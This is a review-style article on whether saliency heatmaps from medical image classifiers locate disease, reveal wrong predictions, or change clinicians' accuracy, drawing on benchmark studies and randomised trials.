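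Locating disease and revealing wrong predictions require different evidence. Researchers test whether heatmaps locate disease by comparing them with an expert's outline. Agreement with experts is the right standard because the question is where the patient's disease is, not what the network used to make its prediction. Heatmaps can warn of wrong predictions only if they differ between wrong and correct predictions and add information beyond the probability the physician already has. Heatmaps can locate disease without revealing errors. For example, if they highlight the lower lungs whenever the network predicts an effusion, they will mark most real effusions, but the maps for false alarms will look the same.

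### Overlap score and hit rate

The overlap score, or intersection over union, is the area that the heatmap and the expert's outline share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. The hit rate is the share of images in which the heatmap's peak falls inside the outline. Suppose a lesion covers 4 cells of a 10 by 10 grid:

| | Cells highlighted | Of these, in the lesion | Overlap score | Peak |
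|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 12 | 3 | 3/13 = 0.23 | Inside, a hit |
| Map B | 4 | 3 | 3/5 = 0.60 | Outside, a miss |

Map A scores higher on one measure and map B on the other. The overlap score depends on the cut-off for counting a cell as highlighted. The hit rate needs no cut-off, but it uses only one point on each map.

Both measures favour large lesions. A peak placed at random falls inside an enlarged heart that covers a fifth of the image 20% of the time, but inside a 200-pixel nodule in a 320 by 320 image only 0.2% of the time. The coarse grid of a class activation map further limits the overlap score for small lesions. If the map highlights one whole cell of 32 by 32 pixels over that nodule, the score can't exceed 200/1,024, or 0.20, even though the grid allows no closer fit.

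A low localization score may result from a problem with the network or with the heatmap. The network may rely on a chest tube instead of the collapsed lung, in which case a faithful heatmap highlights the tube. Or the network may use the lung correctly while the heatmap highlights another area. The developer should replace the network in the first case and the heatmap method in the second, but the score alone can't distinguish them. Erasing the lesion can. If the class score falls much further than it does after equally large edits elsewhere, the network uses the lesion and the heatmap is wrong.

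### Comparison with radiologists

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) made the first large comparison of this kind in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. They tested seven heatmap methods, including Grad-CAM but not SHAP, with several network architectures and ten conditions commonly diagnosed on chest X-rays. Radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group marked the same findings as a human benchmark.

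Grad-CAM generally located the findings better than the other six methods, but all seven did significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM did worst relative to the radiologists on findings that were small or had complex shapes, as one would expect from its coarse grid. It also located findings better when the network was more confident. A physician can therefore trust the location most when the probability is high, but a well-placed map is also partly redundant with that probability.

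Chapagai and colleagues made a similar comparison in November 2026. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on the NIH radiographs. On 520 findings in Stanford radiographs, the peak of the DenseNet's Grad-CAM map fell inside the reference outline 57.5% of the time, and the transformer's did so 38.1% of the time. Radiologists who marked the single most representative point landed inside the outline 88.8% of the time, so a perfect score isn't a realistic target.

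The average combines very different results for different findings. The DenseNet's peak fell inside the expert's box for 96% of enlarged hearts in the NIH radiographs, but for only 5% of cases of pleural thickening (a thickened lining of the lung) in radiographs from Hanoi. The transformer's peak never fell on a pneumothorax in the NIH radiographs.

In the Stanford radiographs, the DenseNet's hit rate rose from 0.541 for all annotated findings to 0.687 for those it had detected, while the transformer's fell from 0.368 to 0.151. Grad-CAM suits this transformer poorly, so the low figure may reflect the map more than the network. A hospital that wants to display locations would have to measure the hit rate for its own network, method and finding.

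### Do the maps work equally well in dense breasts?

Heatmaps can also work well on average but badly for one group of patients. Dense breast tissue can hide tumours on a mammogram because it looks white, as many tumours do. Jaheen tested whether heatmaps locate cancers less well in dense breasts. The audit used three convolutional networks and 1,345 mammogram views with a malignant lesion, 632 of them from dense breasts. It compared Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion, which blurs one small window at a time and records how far the score falls. It did not include SHAP.

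Lesions in the two groups may differ in size, so the audit measures each map against chance. A peak counts as a hit if it lies within 5 mm of the lesion. The chance of a random hit is the area of that zone divided by the area of the breast. The second measure, the energy lift, compares how densely the attribution is packed inside and outside the lesion:

lift = log₂ [(share of attribution inside / area inside) / (share outside / area outside)].

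If a lesion covers 2% of the breast and receives 10% of the attribution, the ratio of attribution density inside the lesion to density outside it is (10/2)/(90/98) = 5.4, and the lift is 2.4 bits. Each additional bit doubles the ratio. A uniform map has a lift of zero whatever the lesion's size. Jaheen mixes 1% of a uniform map into each heatmap because a lesion with no attribution would otherwise have a lift of minus infinity.

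Grad-CAM's peak hit 44% of the lesions in dense breasts and 58% of those in other breasts. Chance doesn't explain the difference, since random peaks would have hit slightly more often in the dense breasts. The table gives the value for dense breasts minus the value for the others:

| Method | Hits per 100 cancers | Lift, unadjusted (bits) | Lift, adjusted (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −14.1 | −0.86 | −0.15 |
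| Integrated gradients | −10.4 | −0.62 | +0.10 |
| Occlusion | −12.7 | −1.27 | −0.56 |

The adjusted column compares similar cases, mainly by accounting for lesion type. Clusters of tiny calcium specks made up 59% of the lesions in dense breasts and 32% of those in other breasts, and their lift was 1.81 bits lower than that of solid lumps. This difference in lesion type alone would lower the average lift for dense breasts by about half a bit (0.27 × 1.81).

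After adjustment, only occlusion had a significant gap, most of which came from one of the three networks. When Jaheen let the adjustment differ between methods, which fitted the data better, all three gaps were about −0.2 bits and none was significant.

Whether adjusting for lesion type is fair depends on why dense breasts have more calcifications in this dataset. If dense tissue hides lumps, so that radiologists mostly find calcifications there, the adjustment removes part of the effect of density. Jaheen therefore also ran the analysis adjusting only for the view, the size of the breast and an indicator of which scanner or site produced the image. Grad-CAM's gap in that analysis was −0.51 bits. The unadjusted figures are the relevant ones for a patient with dense breasts, because they describe the maps she would get.

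Some of the worse maps in dense breasts are probably faithful maps of worse predictions. In the audit, the networks were less accurate there, with an AUROC of 0.755 compared with 0.820. They also relied less on the lesion, since filling it in, relative to filling in other tissue, lowered their scores less than it did in other breasts. The image itself contributes too. A simple filter that marks small bright spots, without any network, also did worse in dense breasts, though by less than the heatmaps did.

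All the images are digitised films from one collection. A radiologist had found every lesion in them, so the results don't cover cancers that dense tissue hides completely.

### Heatmaps as error detectors

A well-placed map is useful only if the finding is real. Chapagai and colleagues therefore also tested whether heatmaps reveal false alarms, both at the training hospital and at new ones. A network flags a finding when its score exceeds a threshold, which the team had set on NIH data. Each combination of a radiograph and a finding counts as one decision, so every network made 303,768 decisions:

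| Site | Radiographs | Labels | Decisions | Wrong flags, DenseNet | Wrong flags, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 21,834 | Extracted from written reports | 262,008 | 64% | 66% |
| Stanford | 720 | Consensus of 3 or 5 radiologists | 5,760 | 47% | 49% |
| Hanoi, two hospitals | 3,000 | Consensus of 5 radiologists | 36,000 | 57% | 63% |

About half or more of the flags were wrong everywhere, so a working error detector would have been valuable.

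The team needed to turn each heatmap into a number without knowing where the lesion was, since nobody marks lesions in advance in routine use. They had software outline the lungs and heart, and drew a slightly larger chest region around them. They then calculated the map's enrichment:

enrichment = share of positive attribution inside the chest / share of the image that the chest covers.

If the chest covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the attribution, the enrichment is 1.5. A uniform map scores 1. Between 96% and 99% of the area that experts marked lay inside the chest, so an accurate map should score well above 1.

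The rival signal was the network's own confidence, measured as the distance between the score and the threshold. The team used AUROC to judge both signals. Here it is the probability that a random correct flag ranks above a random wrong one. They also combined confidence with a second signal, whether the network gave the same probability for the mirror image, and measured how much enrichment improved this combination:

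| Network and site | Confidence alone | Enrichment alone | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| DenseNet, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| DenseNet, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |
| Transformer, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.000 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | +0.005 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | +0.002 |

Confidence detects errors only modestly well, but enrichment did worse in every row and was close to chance in most. The confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011 from adding enrichment to confidence. This limit applies to a detector calibrated once, on data from the training hospital, and then used elsewhere.

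When the team randomised the weights of the output layer, the correlation between the old and new maps was 0.03 for the DenseNet and −0.13 for the transformer. The maps therefore depended on what the networks had learned, but they were still not useful for finding errors.

### The relation that reversed between hospitals

At the NIH, after accounting for confidence, flags were slightly more often wrong when their maps were more concentrated on the chest. The combined detector therefore rated a flag as slightly less likely to be correct when its map looked more plausible. This relationship was reversed for the DenseNet in Hanoi, where flags with more concentrated maps were more often right, and adding the heatmap lowered the detector's AUROC from 0.669 to 0.646.

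The effect on actual flags is easier to picture. The DenseNet raised 1,160 flags in Hanoi, of which 656 were wrong. Suppose a hospital has time to follow up only half of them:

| Flags kept in Hanoi | False-flag rate | Wrong flags among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,160 | 0.566 | 656 |
| The 580 with the highest confidence | 0.421 | About 244 |
| The 580 with the highest enrichment | 0.503 | About 292 |

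In Hanoi, choosing flags by heatmap was better than choosing at random, but it left about 48 more false alarms than choosing by confidence. At the NIH, the same rule was worse than no selection, since 64.8% of the flags it kept were false, compared with 63.6% of all flags.

Much of the reversal probably comes from the mix of findings. Enlarged hearts had a median enrichment of about 1.9 at both sites, while infiltration, a hazy shadow in the lung, had about 1.4 at the NIH and 1.3 in Hanoi. Suppose two hospitals each have 100 flags of both kinds, and enrichment doesn't distinguish correct from wrong flags within either kind:

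| | Correct heart flags | Correct infiltration flags | AUROC of enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 30 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.45 |
| Hospital B | 70 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.75 |

Enrichment only separates heart flags from infiltration flags, yet it appears misleading at hospital A and quite informative at hospital B. The real data look similar. Within single findings, the DenseNet's median AUROC for enrichment was 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi. A physician who already knows which finding the network flagged would therefore learn very little from how much the map concentrates on the chest.

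Differences in the labels and images may have contributed. A program extracted the NIH labels from reports, so some of the NIH flags counted as wrong are probably real findings that the reports or the program missed. Their maps would look like those of real lesions. The beam entered from behind the patient in all the Hanoi radiographs, but in only about three in five of the NIH ones.

The team then had the detector relearn the relation from labelled cases at each new hospital. In Hanoi, the weight on the DenseNet's enrichment changed from slightly negative to clearly positive. Even so, flags improved by only 0.009, with a confidence interval that included zero and had an upper limit of 0.024. The hospital would benefit more from using such cases to reset the thresholds. With the NIH threshold, the DenseNet detected fewer than 1% of oedema cases at Stanford, although it still ranked patients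 with oedema well above those without it.

### Why a false alarm can have a plausible map

A network flags an effusion only when its score is high. In a pooling network, the sum of the class activation map's cells is proportional to the score minus its constant, so a confident flag requires strong positive evidence somewhere in the map, whether or not the flag is correct. Things that resemble an effusion, such as a collapsed lower lung or a raised diaphragm, are also in the chest, so the map of a false alarm highlights the chest just as the map of a real effusion does. The DenseNet's median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and wrong flags at all three sites.

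A rule to distrust any flag whose map points away from the chest would rarely trigger for the DenseNet, because fewer than 3% of its flags had an enrichment below 1. In Hanoi, that is at most 34 flags, so even if all of them were false alarms, the rule would have caught only about 5% of the 656 false alarms there. For the transformer, the rule would have raised far too many warnings, because between 21% and 51% of its Grad-CAM maps fell below 1, depending on the site and on whether the flag was correct.

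For flagged findings, enrichment was almost uncorrelated with confidence. The map therefore contained information that the confidence score did not, but this information had little to do with whether the flag was correct.

The DenseNet's maps were more concentrated on the chest for findings it missed than for findings that were truly absent. The missed findings were often near misses, with real evidence that was too weak to cross the threshold. The model's confidence score already reflects this, since a near miss scores close to the threshold. After relearning with local labels, though, enrichment raised the AUROC for missed findings by 0.030 at Stanford and 0.024 in Hanoi, and by 0.052 for the transformer at Stanford. These are the study's best results for heatmaps, but they come from analyses that the team added afterwards, and they require labelled cases from the new hospital.

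### Does SHAP do better?

Chapagai and colleagues also computed LIME and SHAP maps for the flagged findings on up to 500 radiographs per site. They estimated SHAP values using expected gradients with 50 background radiographs. SHAP was no better at detecting errors. For the DenseNet, the AUROC of its enrichment was 0.454 at the NIH and 0.556 in Hanoi, while LIME's AUROC rose from 0.496 to 0.600. Both shifted in the same direction as Grad-CAM, which suggests that the change between hospitals isn't a fault of one heatmap method. For the transformer, both AUROCs stayed between 0.47 and 0.54 at every site.

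The methods often disagreed about which flags had concentrated maps. The team measured this with the rank correlation between their enrichment values:

| Pair | DenseNet | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM and SHAP | 0.66 to 0.79 | 0.08 to 0.22 |
| Grad-CAM and LIME | 0.06 to 0.45 | 0.08 to 0.22 |
| SHAP and LIME | 0.06 to 0.45 | 0.51 to 0.62 |

The ranges cover the three sites, and where two pairs have the same range, it is the combined range for both. Grad-CAM and SHAP agreed fairly well on the DenseNet, but neither was useful for detecting errors at the NIH, so their agreement would not have been a good reason to trust a prediction there.

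The study reduces each map to one number. Two maps can have the same enrichment even if one highlights the correct lung and the other highlights the wrong one. A physician would notice the difference, but no physicians took part, so the study doesn't measure what a trained reader could learn from the full map. Other summaries, such as the disagreement between methods, might work better. The noisy NIH labels affect the results from the training hospital and the detector fitted there, but not the count of errors at the other two sites, where radiologists supplied the labels.

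### Two studies with more favourable results

Bitew, Almaw and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation*, tested whether heatmaps could help detect wrong predictions on blood smears. Six networks voted on which malaria species, if any, a small cut-out image showed. The team counted how many of three maps (Grad-CAM, LIME and Deep SHAP) overlapped with the annotated parasite by at least 0.5. The prediction was right in 73.8% of cases when no map reached that threshold and in 89.5% when all three did. These figures include images from the networks' training set. On 60 separate test smears, adding the count to the networks' confidence raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.812 to 0.836.

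That gain of 0.024 is statistically significant, but a laboratory couldn't use the check as it stands, because somebody has to mark the parasite first. The count may also partly measure the parasite's size. Each map highlights a quarter of the cut-out, so it can reach an overlap of 0.5 only if the annotated box covers between 12.5% and 50% of the cut-out. A parasite whose box falls outside that range fails the check however good the map is. If such parasites are also harder to classify, the count would predict errors from size alone.

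In *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons*, Poudel and Veksler (2026) report an even clearer pattern in lung CT scans. They trained three networks to detect cancer and found that the LIME maps of wrong predictions mostly highlighted areas outside the lung, while those of correct predictions concentrated inside it. Each network made fewer than ten errors, since the test set was about a tenth of a dataset of 1,190 scans and accuracy ranged from 94% to 99%. Poudel and Veksler judged the maps by eye and did not check whether low confidence would have revealed the same errors.

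Their other result makes it harder to trust a heatmap's location as a warning that a prediction is wrong. The three networks' predictions correlated at 0.99 or above, but their LIME maps correlated at only 0.22 to 0.25. A physician could therefore get nearly the same probability from two of these networks, but a reassuring map from one and a suspicious map from the other.

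## How heatmaps affect physicians' decisions

A heatmap that detects errors poorly by itself might still help a physician who combines it with the patient's history and the rest of the image. To test this, researchers have to compare clinicians' decisions with and without the map, and include cases in which the model is wrong. Such experiments are rare. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) searched five databases, found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations for medical images, and rated only eight as having a low risk of bias.

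### A trial with deliberately biased models

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) randomised 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, laboratory results and a chest radiograph. For each patient, they estimated how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes.

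Clinicians saw two cases without AI and six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model the team had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Another was biased towards heart failure in overweight patients. A co-author told Axios in *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) that its explanation highlighted body fat.

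| Model | Heatmap | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 73.0% | Baseline |
| Standard | No | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard | Yes | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | No | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased | Yes | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who did not (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the maps may have helped a little or not at all. Even a gain of 7.2 points would be well short of the 11.3 points that clinicians lost with the biased predictions. With the standard model, the heatmap group gained 1.5 points more than the other group, but the two groups' confidence intervals overlap so much that this is weak evidence for a benefit.

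The figures also allow a rough estimate of what share of predictions can be biased before AI lowers clinicians' accuracy overall. If a share q of the predictions resembles the biased ones, AI with heatmaps changes accuracy by 4.4(1 − q) − 9.1q percentage points, which is zero when q is about 33%. Without heatmaps, the change is zero when q is about 20%.

These heatmaps were about as clear a warning as a heatmap can give, because they highlighted bone and body fat, which have no obvious bearing on pneumonia or heart failure. Jabbour explains in the University of Michigan article that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. A bright patch over a rib could mean that the network responded to the bone, or that a coarse map of the lung spread past the lung's edge, and the picture looks the same in both cases. Radiologists might have been more suspicious than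 the hospital clinicians in this trial, who usually read radiographs as one part of a wider assessment.

### Plausible explanations of wrong advice

Most false alarms come with a heatmap that looks more reassuring than one highlighting a rib. In a second randomised experiment, which is closer to that situation, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest radiographs with advice from a simulated AI system. The advice was right for six radiographs and wrong for two. One group saw boxes around the regions that supposedly supported the advice, and the other saw a typical radiograph of the suggested diagnosis. Three radiologists had prepared both kinds of explanation by hand, so the boxes were probably tidier than computed heatmaps.

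| AI advice | Accuracy with boxes | Accuracy with example image | Time on advice, boxes | Time on advice, example image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% | 19.0 s | 22.7 s |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% | 19.6 s | 23.5 s |

Boxes had a statistically significant advantage when the advice was correct. Their small disadvantage when the advice was wrong was not statistically significant, but the experiment had only 429 readings with wrong advice, which may have been too few to detect a real difference.

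One radiograph showed a dislocated joint between the collarbone and the breastbone. When the AI named the dislocation and drew a box, all 75 readings were correct. When it wrongly suggested a pleural plaque (a thickened patch on the lining of the lung) and drew a box, only 3 of 23 readings were correct. Accuracy was somewhat better when the wrong advice came with the example image instead, with 9 of 30 readings correct.

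Physicians who saw boxes also agreed with the AI faster, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers interpret this as physicians relying on the AI without verifying its advice. The physicians seemed unaware of this, since the type of explanation did not significantly affect how useful they found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnoses. A study that only asks physicians what they think of a heatmap could miss this kind of effect.

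When the AI's advice was correct, boxes helped radiologists if the AI reported low confidence and other physicians if it reported high confidence. It isn't clear whether the reported confidence or the precision of the boxes caused this difference, because the boxes were less precise at low confidence.

The experiment had no group that saw the advice without an explanation, so it can't show that boxes are better than a prediction alone. It also had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how many of the wrong diagnoses the AI caused.

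### What other comparisons add

The review by Ud Din and colleagues includes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and a saliency map. The 0.8-point gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. Across all 51 studies, the review links attribution maps more often to clinicians' favourable perceptions than to better decisions. It reports more promising results for explanations based on concepts or similar examples.

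*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the participants saw only correct advice. This makes the result hard to interpret, because anything that persuades people to agree with correct advice will raise their accuracy, even a line of text saying "trust the computer". The study acknowledges that wrong advice could have a different effect.

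Neither of the two randomised experiments on chest radiographs used SHAP. They give no reason to expect that clinicians would do better with it, because clinicians would still have to interpret the map and would also have to understand its two colours and its baseline.

### What a second look contributes

The most impressive figures come from a small study without a control group. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (Nady, Salem and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists judged 912 lung CT images, first without a Grad-CAM map and then with one. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and their reading time fell by about a quarter.

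Every radiologist read every image first without the map and then with it. Even without the map, a second reading would have given them another chance to notice what they had missed, and knowing the images would have made them faster. The map may also have revealed the network's answer, which was right for about 99% of the images. A radiologist could then improve by copying that answer, without learning anything from the location of the colours.

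Suppose a radiologist gets 30 images wrong at first. A second look alone might leave 15 errors, adding the network's prediction might leave 5, and adding the map might leave 4. Someone who compared only the first and last readings would attribute 26 corrections to the map, although it was responsible for one. To separate these effects, a study needs one group that rereads the images without help and another that sees only the prediction. Randomising the order and leaving several weeks between readings also helps.

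The result is also less certain than it looks, because the study's 912 test images came from only 24 patients. Each patient contributed 38 images, all with the same label. Accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, which means errors fell from about 30 to about one. A physician who changed their mind about a single patient could correct up to 38 answers, more than the whole improvement.

### Why ratings are a poor substitute

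Other studies ask clinicians for their opinions of the maps but don't measure their diagnoses. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* (Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026), three blood pathologists each rated 50 Grad-CAM maps. On a scale from 1 to 5, the maps averaged 4.3 for highlighting relevant parts of the cell and 3.6 for providing enough information for a diagnosis. No two pathologists rated the same map, so the study couldn't measure whether they agreed.

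More importantly, of the 15 maps for wrong predictions, nine left the pathologists reporting less trust and six left them reporting the same or more. Mehmood and colleagues describe the nine as correctly flagged errors and the six as false reassurance. However, the pathologists reported their trust after learning the true label, so hindsight could explain the nine drops in trust. The study also reports that trust fell in only 1.3% of all 150 cases, which is two cases and conflicts with the nine reported here.

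Seven radiologists were much more critical in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues, 2025). They examined five heatmaps of MRI scans from a network that detects distal myopathy, a group of inherited muscle diseases. None agreed that the maps were specific. They complained about highlights outside the muscles, incomplete coverage and a colour scale that didn't seem to match the image. Five said they fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust.

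Yet the network was right for about 95% of the scans in cross-validation. Bad heatmaps had apparently made the radiologists distrust a fairly accurate classifier, which could be as harmful as too much trust. Their criticism of the maps was reasonable, because in a deletion test, blurring the most highlighted regions first had almost the same average effect on the output as blurring the least highlighted first. The team also computed SHAP heatmaps, which overlapped less with a senior radiologist's outlines, but did not show them to the seven radiologists.

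Under the rules of Ud Din and colleagues, any study with fewer than ten clinicians has a high risk of bias, including all three of these. Most heatmaps, however, are never tested with clinicians even in small studies. Only one of the 24 studies reviewed in *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Fahad, Sadib and colleagues, 2026) was a human-centred evaluation of explanations.

### The argument about false reassurance

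Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) give the best-known argument against showing such explanations to physicians in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. They point out that a heatmap shows where the network responded but not what it recognised there. Physicians tend to assume that the network's reason was the one they would have had, so a map in the right place makes the prediction seem better founded than it is.

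They still consider explanations useful to developers who are looking for faults or describing how a system behaves in general. For decisions about individual patients, they would rely on thorough validation in different populations, much as doctors prescribe some drugs that have proved effective in trials although nobody fully understands how they work.

Validation measures a model's average performance, but a physician has to decide about one patient, who may be the kind the model gets wrong. A heatmap could then be the only visible sign of a problem, which is a good reason to want one. In the trial with biased models, however, clinicians mostly did not act on such warnings. Training might change that, but the trial doesn't show whether it would.

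A heatmap can be useful even if it doesn't explain the classifier's prediction, because a physician can use it to find places worth checking. Its value then depends on how often it marks real disease, which a hospital can measure. The experiment with boxes supports this use. For a radiograph with a rib fracture, 64% of the readings were correct when a box marked the fracture, compared with 46% when the physicians saw an example image instead. But a heatmap that marks the wrong place can also discourage the physician from looking elsewhere.

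The evidence that heatmaps fail to protect physicians from bad predictions is stronger than the evidence that they make physicians' decisions worse. When the models were biased, physicians were slightly more accurate with heatmaps than without. But those heatmaps looked odd, and only a heatmap that looks right can give false reassurance. The experiment with boxes included convincing explanations of wrong advice. Compared with example images, the boxes led physicians to agree faster but did not clearly reduce their accuracy. A trial that compared wrong predictions with and without a plausible heatmap would be more conclusive than either study.

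### What to print beside a heatmap

If a hospital does show heatmaps, the text beside them should answer the questions that the colours can't. For a flagged effusion, it could read:

> The model gave pleural effusion a probability of 0.62, above the 0.50 threshold for flagging. At this hospital, 55 of 100 flags in this range were correct. When an effusion was present, the map's peak fell on it in 70 of 100 cases. The map does not show whether the finding is real.

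The numbers here are invented, and each hospital would have to measure its own. It would need the share of flags that are correct, because a probability of 0.62 from a poorly calibrated network doesn't mean that 62 of 100 such patients have an effusion. It would also need a separate hit rate for each finding, because the same network can locate one finding well and another hardly at all.

The map needs a fixed colour scale with a legend. For SHAP, the legend should also give the unit, and the text should name the comparison images, for instance "compared with 100 radiographs without an effusion". Otherwise a physician may read blue as healthy tissue, when it only means that the region lowered the score relative to those images.

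The screen that shows the heatmap should also list the network's known failures, in terms the physician can check. "Often misses effusions in patients lying down" is more useful than "performance may vary". If developers have found that the network responds to chest tubes, the physician should see a warning whenever an image contains one.

Where the software allows it, physicians should record a first impression before they see the prediction and the map. The hospital can later count how often they changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one afterwards, although recording first impressions doesn't prevent over-reliance.

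### When to withhold the map

By default, the software should not show physicians a map for a finding that scores below the threshold, because the bright colours suggest a finding that the network didn't detect. It should also hide maps for findings whose hit rate is close to chance, and maps from any method that failed the randomisation or deletion tests on this network. Developers can still inspect these maps when they look for faults.

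If the prediction itself is doubtful, hiding only the heatmap still shows physicians the main source of harm, the prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared the treatment decisions of 259 clinicians without AI, with every prediction shown, and with potentially harmful predictions withheld. Withholding them reduced the overall harm from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice too readily, but clinicians missed more cases in which the patient had the condition.

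One possible reason is that clinicians took a missing prediction to mean that nothing was wrong. The screen should therefore say that the system has no reliable result for this image, and that the physician should read the image as they would without AI.

A hospital would also find it harder to choose which predictions to withhold. The experiment used the patients' actual diagnoses to identify harmful predictions, then added some mistakes to make the selection more realistic. A hospital doesn't yet have the diagnosis in routine use, and the network's confidence is only a modestly good guide to which flags are correct. A hospital that withholds predictions should count both the errors it prevents and the cases that physicians miss as a result.

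### SHAP values for named measurements

A SHAP value for a measurement gives the physician something to check that a heatmap doesn't. Consider a logistic regression that uses the cardiothoracic ratio, which is the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest. Suppose that its coefficient is 10, the average ratio in the comparison group is 0.48 and this patient's ratio is 0.58. The SHAP value on the scale of the class score is

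10 × (0.58 − 0.48) = 1.0.

If the base score is −1 and all the other measurements are average, the ratio raises the score to 0 and the probability from 0.27 to 0.50. The physician can check the ratio by measuring the heart on the radiograph, and can see how much a mistake in it changed the result. If the software traced the heart's outline badly and the true ratio is 0.50, the SHAP value falls to 0.2, the score to −0.8 and the probability to 0.31.

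A SHAP map of the pixels might give the heart region the same total of 1.0, but it would not show whether the network responded to the heart's width, its brightness or a pacemaker in front of it. The physician would therefore have no number to correct. Learned features with names such as "DL-3" have the same drawback, even though software lists them in a table beside real measurements.

Named measurements can also mislead, because they are easy to mistake for medical causes. The value of 1.0 means that this model gave the patient a higher score than it would have with an average ratio. It doesn't mean that the wide heart caused the disease, or that shrinking it through treatment would lower the patient's risk by the same amount.
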